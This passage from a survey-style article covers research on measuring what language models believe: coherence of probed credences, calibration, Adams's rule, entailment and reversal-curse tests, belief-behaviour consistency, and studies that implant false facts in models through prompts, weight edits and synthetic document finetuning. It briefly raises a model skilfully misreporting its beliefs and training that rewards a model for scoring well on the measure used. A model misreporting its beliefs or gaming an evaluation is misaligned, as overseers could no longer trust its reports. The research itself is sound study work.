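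At most 0.21% of the combinations were exactly coherent in any model and subject, but the median distance to the nearest coherent readings was only 0.015 per number for the locations of cities, 0.052 for the uses of medicines and 0.062 for the meanings of words. Exact coherence is also a strict standard. In the three-valued logic that Dies and colleagues adopt, "Given x, P" has the same value as P unless x is false. If the probe gives x a 0.01 chance of being false, the readings for the conditional and for P may differ by no more than 0.01, so a tiny error in the probe breaks the rule. Ordinary conditional probability works differently, since learning x can make P much more likely.

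The tests covered only two statements at a time, along with the conditional joining them, so they could miss a conflict like the one in the three-question example. The small distances make it reasonable to treat these probe readings as approximate probabilities for pairs of simple facts, but they are not evidence that the readings are coherent across the whole set.

### Whether good calibration implies coherence

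A model is calibrated if 70% of the statements to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other probability. Developers often report calibration as evidence that a model's probabilities are trustworthy, but calibration does not guarantee that those probabilities are coherent.

Calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is informative or coherent. Matta and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns the same confidence to every answer, equal to its overall success rate. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence carries no information about any particular answer. A similar model, which gives 0.5 to each of Li and colleagues' three labels and to each of their negations, is also incoherent. Exactly three of these six statements are always true, so the model is calibrated, and each label and its negation add up to 1. But the three labels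 add up to 1.5, so a bettor can win 0.5 for certain by selling a ticket on each label.

A model can even be informative and calibrated on each form of a question and still contradict itself. Suppose it has memorised two reference books on bridges. Half of the bridges opened before 1900, and each book classifies 80% of the bridges correctly, with independent errors. The model uses the first book to judge A, the statement that a bridge opened before 1900, and the second to judge not-A. It gives each statement a probability of 0.8 if the book supports it and 0.2 otherwise. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated. But the books disagree about 32% of the bridges, and for these the model gives 0.8 to both A and not-A, or 0.2 to both.

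A stricter form of calibration does imply coherence. It groups the bridges by their whole set of readings, so that all those with 0.8 for A and 0.8 for not-A are together, and requires every reading to match the frequency within its group. These frequencies are coherent because they are averages over actual bridges, each of which corresponds to one possible world, so readings that match them must be coherent too. In the example, only half of the bridges in that group opened before 1900, so both readings are too high by 0.3. Incoherent readings are always miscalibrated in this stricter sense, but the usual tests miss this because they check each reading separately.

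Coherence does not imply calibration. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

In practice the two kinds of quality often go together. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rankings by coherence and by Brier score (which rewards calibration along with other aspects of accuracy) had a correlation of 0.91. Coherence varied by a factor of about 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Part of the correlation could reflect general ability, since a stronger model may be better at both.

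Matta, Naphade and Zou claim in *Rethinking LLM Confidence* that common ways of reducing calibration error leave violations of the probability laws unchanged, but their measurements are mixed. Prompting LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to reason step by step reduced its calibration error by 22% and its deviation from the product rule by 41%. A version of Llama-3.1-70B trained further on human feedback had a slightly lower calibration error than the original but a product-rule deviation 15% higher. None of the three readings in their main experiment was well calibrated. The root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.251 for agreement between samples and at least 0.7 for the other two. The constructed examples are therefore still the better evidence that a calibrated model can be incoherent.

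## Testing whether a model believes what follows from its beliefs

If a model affirms that a bridge opened in 1887 but has no view on whether it opened before 1900, it has missed an obvious consequence. Before testing for gaps like this, a researcher needs to know how confident a model should be in a conclusion when it is unsure of the premises.

### The preface paradox and Adams's rule

In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author who has carefully checked every claim in their book and believes each one. The author also knows that almost every long book contains a mistake, and admits in the preface that this one must too. The claims and the admission cannot all be true, yet each belief seems reasonable on its own.

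If the author's full beliefs were deductively closed, the author would have to believe the conjunction of all the claims, which flatly contradicts the preface. Credences avoid the problem. Suppose the book makes 200 claims, the author gives each a credence of 0.99, and the errors are independent. The probability that every claim is true is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so the author should be about 87% sure that the book contains a mistake. These credences are coherent. The paradox appears only when we turn each high credence into a full belief and then expect the full beliefs to be closed. (Some philosophers keep the full beliefs and reply that the author holds the claims and the preface in separate fragments.)

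Uncertainty does not excuse a believer from logic altogether, and the philosopher Ernest Adams worked out what remains. Let the uncertainty of a statement, u, be 1 minus the credence in it. If an argument from premises P₁ to Pₙ to a conclusion C is valid, then coherent credences satisfy

u(C) ≤ u(P₁) + u(P₂) + … + u(Pₙ)

Because the argument is valid, at least one premise is false in every world where C is false. The total weight of the worlds where some premise is false is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, so C's uncertainty can't exceed that sum.

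In the bridge example, the readings of 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B have uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.3, so the uncertainty of "A and B" can be at most 0.5. The reading of 0.3 for "A and B" fails because its uncertainty is 0.7. A reading of 0.55 would pass, even though it is below the readings for both premises and below the 0.65 threshold used earlier for full belief. Adams's rule gives the same lower limit for conjunctions as before, but it covers every valid argument.

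| Number of premises | Credence in each | Lowest credence the rule allows in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0 |

Arguments with a single premise give the strictest tests, because a coherent believer must find the conclusion at least as credible as the premise. An argument with many uncertain premises tests nothing, since a coherent believer may reject its conclusion outright.

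### Running the test

Suppose the premise is "the bridge opened in 1887", the conditional is "if it opened in 1887, it opened before 1900", and the conclusion is "it opened before 1900".

1. Read the premise and the conditional in separate sessions and in several wordings. Keep the case only if the model gives both a high credence.
2. Work out the limit. With 0.9 for the premise and 0.95 for the conditional, the conclusion needs at least 0.85.
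3. Ask about the conclusion in a new session, so that the earlier questions can't prompt the inference.
4. If the conclusion falls short, record whether the result is silence, ignorance or denial.

Silence means the model gives no verdict, perhaps because it declines to answer. Its credence is then unknown, so silence isn't yet a violation of Adams's rule. Ignorance means the model answers but its credence stays near 0.5, which violates the rule when the rule requires at least 0.85. Denial means the model is confident the conclusion is false, which is an outright inconsistency. A credence computed only from answers that agree or disagree leaves out silence, so the researcher should also report how often the model declined.

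Follow-up questions help to find the cause.

| Cause | Result on follow-up |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model turns out not to hold the premise or the conditional when the researcher rewords the question |
| Failed retrieval | The model holds both separately, and reaches the conclusion once both appear in the prompt |
| Failed inference | The model still misses the conclusion with both in the prompt |

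A model that gives the right conclusion may have learned it directly instead of inferring it. Repeating the last test with invented names prevents the model from answering from memory.

### Early entailment tests

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first such tests in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, using models with about 100 million parameters, tiny by present standards. They paired statements such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain", and also changed a model's verdict on the first to see whether its verdict on the second would change accordingly. The models were consistent across paraphrases less than 70% of the time, and their results on entailment were mixed. Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

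The viper example leaves out a premise, that vertebrates have brains. A model that lacks this belief can accept the first statement and reject the second without being inconsistent. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem using Leap-of-Thought, a dataset of linked statements such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". They counted a case only if the model accepted the first two statements. Among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, Claude Instant 1.2 was the most accurate and the most coherent, but there was no clear trend overall.

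A model that answers "yes" to everything gets a perfect score on this measure. Adding conclusions that the model ought to reject, such as "the bridge opened after 1900", would expose such a model. Yes-or-no answers also hide uncertainty. A model that gives 0.7 to the premise, 0.7 to the conditional and 0.4 to the conclusion would answer "yes", "yes" and "no", and the test would mark it as incoherent. But Adams's rule requires only 0.4 for the conclusion, so the model's credences may be coherent.

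A correct "yes" about blackbirds also doesn't show that the model used the other two statements, since plenty of text mentions blackbirds' wings. A better test uses facts whose consequences the model has probably never read.

### Facts that work in one direction

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues tested this by training models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and then asking who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models gave the right name no more probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It correctly answered 79% of questions about celebrities' parents, such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% of the reverse questions, which named the parent and asked for the child. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse.

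Models could reverse a fact when it appeared in the prompt, so their failure to reverse facts learned in training looks like failed retrieval. The information is in the weights, but a question asked in the reverse direction does not retrieve it.

A fair test has to reverse the relation correctly, because "Ann is a sculptor" does not entail "the sculptor is Ann". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two names in a statement may instead test whether a model reverses facts too readily. Even a correctly reversed question can be a poor test if it has several right answers. If Smith designed ten bridges, any of them answers "Which bridge did Smith design?", so "Did Smith design this bridge?" is a better question because it has a single right answer.

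Researchers have since reduced the reversal curse by changing how models learn. One approach hides words anywhere in a sentence and trains the model to restore them, instead of always predicting the next word. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared two versions of this approach on four reversal benchmarks in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They found that a model learns to answer in reverse only if training explicitly makes it predict the entity that the original sentence starts from. They also found little evidence that successful models store a fact once, in a form they can use in both directions. The models' internal representations looked more like separate entries for the forward and reverse directions.

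A model that answers correctly in both directions seems to have inferred one answer from the other, but it may have learned them separately. If so, a researcher who corrects the forward answer could leave the reverse one unchanged, and the model would then contradict itself.

### Two steps without written reasoning

Many consequences follow only from two facts together. Someone who knows that Smith designed a bridge and that Smith was born in Leeds can work out where the bridge's designer was born. Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and once a model has written "Smith", the second step is easy. Without written reasoning, the model must find "Smith" internally and use it to look up the second fact before it produces the first word of its answer.

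*Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) proposes a way to train models to reason in their internal states. In one test, the training data contained all the facts needed to answer the two-step questions. The new method did about as well as written reasoning and more than 20% better than the other methods that don't write out the reasoning. Those methods fell short even though the models had seen every fact they needed. If a model answers correctly only when it can write out the steps, it has the knowledge and can make the inference, so without writing it probably fails to retrieve what it knows.

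Correct answers are harder to interpret than failures. For questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 had answered correctly, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) looked for the layer at which each entity in the chain first became readable from the activations. It found that, for questions with three or four steps, the final answer became readable at the last token in an earlier layer, on average, than the first intermediate entity. If the models had worked through the chain in order, the intermediate entity should have become readable first. They may have used a direct association between the question and the answer, although the decoding method could also have missed an intermediate entity that was there.

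### Changing a belief and checking what follows

To control what a model has learned, researchers can give it a new belief, preferably a false one, and then check whether its other answers change to match. For example, a model that comes to believe cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should also set a smart oven to 450°F when baking a cake.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20. The second was AlphaEdit, a method that directly changes the weights associated with a fact. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on tens of thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true.

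They then tested consequences less and less directly related to each false fact. For the cake fact, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Models given the prompt or the documents usually used the false fact, except when it was wildly implausible. AlphaEdit did badly, often changing one aspect or consequence of the fact and leaving the rest unchanged.

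It isn't always clear what should follow from a false fact. If gravity followed an inverse-cube law, the year might have a different length, or something else might keep it the same, depending on which old beliefs the model gives up. Slocum and colleagues dealt with this by writing a detailed description of a world where the fact holds, including some of its implications, and basing the training documents on it. But the documents may include some of the consequences being tested, so a correct answer about ovens is weaker evidence of inference than it first appears. More distant effects are better evidence. For example, models that had learned the false law of gravity also changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

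The scoring also leaves out refusals. A second model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous responses. On direct questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the original model refused to answer about half the time and the trained model about 20% of the time. The reported rates cover only the remaining answers, so they measure how often the model affirms or denies the false fact when it takes a side.

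A model could draw the right consequences from a claim without believing it. When told that they had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, the model trained on documents mostly kept the implanted belief, while the prompted model often dropped it. The prompted model had been reasoning from a supposition, as a person does when working out what would happen in a novel.

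Even document training produced conflicts. One model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems but marked it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. When Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and check for contradictions with other facts, its implanted beliefs barely changed. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on 450°F.

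Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal states with ordinary truth probes. Most facts implanted by prompt or by documents resembled true statements, and the facts they replaced resembled false ones. A stricter test used a Llama 3.1 8B model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, and searched for any direction that separated the false ones from the true ones. It identified most of the false facts, but missed all the false events after the cutoff and three of the five false but plausible events before it. They point out that a model may still believe a false fact that a probe can distinguish from true ones. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, which the probe may have detected.

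The follow-up test for failed retrieval puts the premises in the prompt, and here too the model may go along with a premise without believing it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make a small model, Qwen3-8B, believe any new fact placed in a special tag. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in that tag. They counted a response as belief only if it acted on the fact without mentioning where the fact came from. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

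The original model may have been able to draw the conclusions despite its 0.09. When it went along with a fact in the tag, it nearly always attributed the fact to the prompt. If that doesn't count as believing the fact, then a model that reaches a conclusion from premises in the prompt has shown that it can make the inference, but not that it believes the premises.

Sutradhar and Roger also translated the activations in the model's middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but not when the trained model did. But the trained model backed down when a user was sceptical more often than models trained on documents about a single fact. A further round of training rewarded it for not mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this also made the scores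 less trustworthy, because it trained the model to do well on the measure they were using.

### Neighbor-Consistency Belief

Implanting a fact takes a training run, so it is a slow way to check beliefs that a model already has. The Neighbor-Consistency Belief score from *Illusions of Confidence?* uses only questions. It takes a target fact and several neighbouring ones, including prerequisites, logical implications and facts on the same theme. If p is how often the model answers the target correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same frequencies for the m neighbours, then

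score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Suppose a model always names the right architect for a bridge and answers four related questions correctly 100%, 100%, 90% and 10% of the time. The score is the geometric mean of these four rates, which is the fourth root of their product, 0.09, or about 0.55. Their plain average is 0.75. If the model never answers one of the related questions correctly, the score is zero.

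The main experiment used facts that each model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Simulated peers then argued for a wrong answer or talked about it at length. Accuracy fell much more on the facts with the lowest scores.

| Model | Fall in accuracy, highest-scoring 35% | Fall in accuracy, lowest-scoring 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% |
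| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

The score helps predict which answers will hold up, but it doesn't test closure, because it compares the model's answers about neighbouring facts with the correct answers and not with the model's own beliefs. A model that named the right architect but was wrong about where he was born and when he died would score low because it lacked knowledge, even if it contradicted nothing it believed. Many of the neighbouring facts also don't follow from the target fact. To test closure, a researcher could keep only the logical implications and grade each one against what follows from the model's own answers.

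Reconsidering an answer in a second turn reduced the damage in nearly every setting, but reasoning step by step before answering sometimes made it worse. For the low-scoring facts in Qwen2.5, step-by-step reasoning increased the fall from 25.7% to 31.6%. Written reasoning can help a model combine two facts, but it also lets a misleading context influence the answer more.

### Proof steps that a model rejects when asked

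A model can also assert a consequence that doesn't follow. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, had models write proofs for 300 problems in propositional logic and checked every step by machine. At one point GPT-5.2 derived P from "Q or P". When asked separately whether P follows, it correctly said no and gave the counterexample where Q is true and P is false.

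Arkoudas and Batzoglou repeated this with nine leading models of 2025 and early 2026. They took one faulty step from each proof that contained a logical error and asked the model that wrote the proof whether the step was valid. Every model rejected all of its own faulty steps, and on average rated the questions easy or trivial.

They summarise such conflicts with an Epistemic Stability Index. Let f be the share of a model's proofs that contain a step the model itself rejects. The index is

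ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5f) / log 6

The score is 1 when no proof conflicts with the model's separate verdicts and 0 when every proof does. The logarithm gives more weight to small amounts of conflict.

| Model | Conflicting proofs out of 300 | Share | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
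| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |

The index is easy to misread as a probability. Arkoudas and Batzoglou do this when they put the chance that a GPT-5.2 proof conflicts with the model's own verdicts at nearly 40%. The actual share is 19%. They also conclude that a proof is more likely than not to conflict for more than half of the nine models, but this holds for only two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Since every model recognised all of its sampled errors, the index here only reflects how many proofs contained a logical error. A model also improves its score by giving up without writing a proof, as o3 often did, because there is then no proof to conflict with its verdicts.

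The models classify these steps as invalid when asked about them separately, so the errors are not due to missing knowledge. Some may come from retrieving the wrong premise. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro fallaciously derived P from "if P then R" and R, but P does follow from R and a neighbouring premise, "if not P then not R". Other errors, such as deriving a contradiction from one statement and the negation of a different one, are harder to explain this way and look more like failed inference. The separate question cannot distinguish these causes because it includes the formulas, so the model doesn't have to look them up. A researcher could instead have the model check the step within the proof, first with the premises given only by name and then with the formulas written out. If the model catches the error only in the second case, it was probably looking up the wrong premise.

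## Telling noisy readings of one belief from conflicting beliefs

Readings of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for not-A could have three explanations. The model may have one belief about the bridge, perhaps a credence of 0.7, which both questions measure with some error. It may represent the bridge's age correctly but have a faulty readout that misreports this internal state for one kind of question. Or it may have two conflicting beliefs, one behind its answers about A and the other behind its answers about not-A. These explanations predict different patterns in the model's other answers and actions, so a researcher needs many responses about many cases to tell them apart.

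### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects imperfectly. They give a model a case with an unknown yes-or-no fact, send it 16 separate prompts about that fact, and test whether a single number z between 0 and 1 can account for all the responses. If it can, they interpret z as the model's degree of belief.

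The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, which is medical, the model reads a patient's details and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to identify the werewolves, and judges whether a particular player is one. In the third, it predicts which of two versions of a social-science survey experiment produced the higher average response.

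Three of the 16 prompts ask how likely the fact is, as a number, on a verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as one of five ranges. One asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 are decisions with stated terms, in three framings:

- Threshold: screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%.
- Costs: missing a sick patient is 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as screening a healthy one.
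- Bet: win 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the patient has the disease, and lose 1 point otherwise.

The framings match because a bet that wins 2 points and loses 1 breaks even at a probability of 1/3. Anyone trying to maximise expected points should therefore accept it in exactly the cases where they should screen under the 33.3% rule.

For each yes-or-no decision, the link between belief and action is

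logit Pr(action) = α + β·logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z))

Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same for all cases in a domain. β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The action has a probability of one half when logit(z) = −α/β, and this value of z is the model's effective threshold for the prompt. If β is large, the model switches sharply at the threshold, and if β is near zero, its belief hardly affects the decision. The model's stated numerical probability equals z on average, which fixes the scale of z. The equations treat the 16 responses as independent given z, so any correlation between them must come from z.

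These restrictions are necessary because one real number can encode anything if the links are flexible enough. For example, its decimal digits could list the 16 answers.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the αs and βs on one set of cases and tested them on another. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or did the reverse.

### A stated 60% and a refused bet

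Suppose a model states a 60% probability that a patient has kidney disease but declines a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has it and loses 1 point otherwise. At 60%, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, so the model ought to accept. Declining the bet seems to contradict its stated belief.

Now suppose that the model's responses on other patients give α = −1.7 and β = 2 for this bet. Its effective threshold is then about 0.70 instead of 0.33. For the matching prompt, which tells it to screen if the probability is at least 33.3%, suppose they give α = 1.39 and β = 2, which puts the threshold at 0.33 as instructed. (These values are invented.)

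| Belief z | Probability of screening under the 33.3% rule | Probability of accepting the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

With z = 0.6, the model states 60%, usually screens the patient, and usually declines the bet. One belief fits all three responses because the model's confidence threshold is higher for betting than for screening.

The threshold has independent support because it comes from hundreds of other patients and has to predict responses that weren't used to estimate it. If the model accepted bets on patients at 0.3 as often as on patients at 0.9, β would be near zero, and no choice of α would help.

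### How well one belief predicts

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, ranging from Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, predictions from z ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, whose decisions still moved in the same direction as z, but weakly and noisily.

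In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder used one α and one β for all 12 decisions with stated terms, rather than fitting each framing separately. They measured z relative to the threshold that the prompt implies, then predicted decisions in a framing or domain they had left out of the estimation. The predictions stayed accurate for the best models but got worse for weaker ones.

In the weaker models, prompts with identical payoffs had different effective thresholds depending on the framing, often a higher one for bets. This difference was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, whose thresholds were also the closest to the instructions. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even a weaker model can have a degree of belief that all its decisions reflect, but that different framings may put it on different numerical scales. A researcher who compares the raw numbers would then mistake one belief for several conflicting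 ones.

They also checked whether a second hidden number would improve the predictions, as it should if one belief governed a model's reports and another governed its bets. It made almost no difference over all 27 combinations of model and domain. Replacing the equation's straight line with more flexible curves didn't help either.

This is good evidence against separate beliefs for talking and for acting, at least in decisions of this kind. However, all 16 prompts concern the same event, and none asks about its negation, which is the kind of question that produced the bridge's incoherent readings. Smolin and Wilder also kept only the cases where they could parse all 16 responses. They kept 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, and the discarded ones may have been less orderly. For most other models, they kept nearly all the cases.

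For capable models, a researcher usually doesn't need all 16 prompts. The stated probability alone had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other responses together. In weak models, it was a considerably poorer summary of those responses.

### What would take two numbers

The same reasoning applies to a statement and its negation. A single z can always fit one reading of each, since the two prompts may have different scales. To rule out a single belief, a researcher needs several wordings of each question and many bridges.

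The earlier model judges A from one reference book and not-A from another, and the books disagree about 32% of bridges. The model affirms both A and not-A for half of those bridges and denies both for the other half. Suppose that rewording either question never changes the answer.

If the answers depended on a single z, then without noise the answer about A would switch at one fixed value of z and the answer about not-A at another. The model would contradict itself for bridges with z between the two values, always in the same way. For example, if it affirms A above 0.4 and denies not-A only above 0.7, it affirms both between 0.4 and 0.7 and never denies both. If the two values were swapped, it would deny both in that range and never affirm both. The model with two books affirms both for 16% of bridges and denies both for another 16%, so describing it takes two numbers.

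A constant lean towards "yes" produces only contradictions in which a statement and its negation are both affirmed. Conflicting sources of belief can also produce contradictions in which both are denied, but so can random noise. The researcher must therefore first measure how well different wordings of the same question agree.

### Whether a stated probability leaves something out

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's stated probability could be the belief that guides its decisions, without assuming anything about the model's preferences.

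Their first test checks for sufficiency, the condition in Wilder's account that a belief sum up everything the agent knows about the outcome. Among all the patients to whom a model assigns a 30% probability of heart disease, it may diagnose the disease in some and not in others when asked in a separate session. If the stated 30% is sufficient, the patients it diagnosed should be no more likely to be ill than the rest. In symbols, the action a must be independent of the true state θ given the stated probability p.

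A model that states random probabilities and takes random actions passes this test, so Yamin and colleagues add a second one, for monotonicity. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are more worthwhile if the patient is ill. Let d be the extra value of an action when the patient is ill compared with when they are healthy, and q(p) the probability of choosing it when the stated probability is p. Then for any p below p′,

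Σ q(p)·d ≤ Σ q(p′)·d, summing over the actions.

For example, let d be 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.5 for deferring the decision and 0 for ruling the disease out. If the model chooses these 10%, 40% and 50% of the time when it states 0.2, the sum is 0.30. If it chooses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time when it states 0.6, the sum is 0.65, so the model passes the test. Since nobody knows the model's values for d, Yamin and colleagues search for values that satisfy the inequality and count a failure only if none exist.

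They proved that a model passes both tests exactly when some roughly rational agent whose beliefs match the stated probabilities would behave the same way. Behaviour can't establish more than this without assumptions about the model's goals. Passing both tests doesn't rule out that the model is skilfully misreporting its beliefs.

They applied the tests to GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama-4 Scout, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. To see how badly it failed, they predicted the patients' true conditions from the model's stated probability alone, then added its decision as a second predictor and measured how much the error fell.

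| Model | Average fall in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

The discrepancies are small on average for the strongest models, as Yamin and colleagues say, but they depend as much on the task as on the model. On heart disease, the fall was 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22.4% for DeepSeek-R1. The results for monotonicity were better. Choices clearly moved in the right direction in nine combinations of model and task, the data were compatible with weak monotonicity in six, and only Llama-4 Scout on fever clearly failed.

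A failure of sufficiency doesn't imply two beliefs. If a model rounds both 0.26 and 0.34 to "0.3" but uses the finer values when it decides, its decisions will contain information that its report lacks, though it has only one belief. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this explanation. When they conditioned on z, inferred from all 16 responses, instead of a single report, the leftover dependence averaged less than 5% in relative terms for highly capable models. (That z draws partly on the decision under test, which may flatter the result.)

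Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. If a model gives a patient a 0.4 probability of having some trait, and a probability of heart disease of 0.5 with the trait and 0.2 without it, then its probability of heart disease when the trait is unknown should be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. The models typically missed such totals by much more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. So a model can act in line with its stated probabilities even when those probabilities break the laws of probability.

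### Bets against stated beliefs

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They measured seven models' confidence in each outcome of open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then had the models bet on the same questions at the market's odds. The prompt told the models to bet in line with their beliefs. Most of the models could work out the right bet on simple problems such as a fair coin toss.

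On the real questions, the models often bet against their own readings. If a model believes an event is 60% likely and the market's price implies 40%, it should bet on the event, whatever the size of the bet. In every setting, at most 79% of a model's bets went to the side its reading favoured, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini mostly bet on the other side. The directions of the bets largely agreed under two different instructions about what to maximise, so the bets were not random.

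In another experiment, Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models stood by them. A model should stand by confident answers more often than doubtful ones, and the experiment scored how well each model did this on a scale from −1 to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B on short factual questions, the score was 0.64 when confidence was measured by the agreement of repeated answers but −0.89 when it was taken from token probabilities, although the model's behaviour was the same in both calculations. The negative score means that the model tended to give up the answers most readily when their token probabilities indicated high confidence.

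Their results on updating from new evidence are also discouraging. They gave each model some of a patient's measurements, read its probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and read the probability again. The second reading differed widely from the value given by Bayes' theorem, and for every model except GPT-4o it predicted the diagnosis worse than the first reading. But the Bayesian value relied on the model's own estimates of how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, so poor estimates would look like poor updating.

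Pal and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap between confidence and action. The methods of reading confidence may miss the belief that the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed belief. They think both probably contribute. The result for Llama supports the first explanation, because two readings gave opposite results, so at least one must be a bad measure of whatever governs the behaviour.

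### Why the studies disagree

These studies mean different things by coherence.

| Study | Source of the belief | What the model's actions must match | Models include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | One reading | The best bet given that reading | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Yamin and colleagues | One stated probability | Some set of preferences | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Smolin and Wilder | Several responses together | A curve fitted to each prompt | GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Terra |

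The model that states 60% and declines the bet is inconsistent by the first standard but can satisfy the other two. Those weaker standards are enough for predicting what the model will do, but anyone who wants to give it a decision rule and have it followed needs the strict one.

The models also differ in strength. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models set their own thresholds for bets, which Pal and colleagues would count as a mismatch. The two sets of results therefore agree more than they first appear to, and the newer set gives some reason to expect the mismatch to shrink as models improve. However, neither set shows that GPT-5.6 Terra would do well on Metaculus.

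The tasks also differ in what the model sees when it bets. In the kidney-disease prompts, the model sees the same facts whether it states a probability or bets. In the Metaculus experiment, it sees the market's price only when it bets, and the prompt says that the market is fair. The price is evidence, and a model that trusted it completely would adopt the market's probability and have no reason to prefer either side. That could explain bets unrelated to the earlier reading, but it doesn't explain why the GPT models bet against their earlier readings more often than not. Perhaps they followed some rule based on the price, such as backing the favourite.

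When a strong model makes a simple decision with all the evidence in the prompt, imperfect readings of one belief explain the inconsistency better than conflicting beliefs do. None of the three studies settles how to explain conflicts between logically related statements.

### Right inside, wrong in the answer

Behaviour alone can't show whether a wrong answer comes from a wrong belief or a faulty readout. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared probe readings with answers in six open-weight models, before and after post-training, which turns a model that only predicts text into an assistant. One of his tests used 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", with one true and one false statement in each pair.

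He measured both probes and answers by d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from research on human perception. For each statement, take the log probability of the answer "True" minus that of "False". If these scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for true statements and one for false, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Laubrock calculated it from the AUROC:

d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

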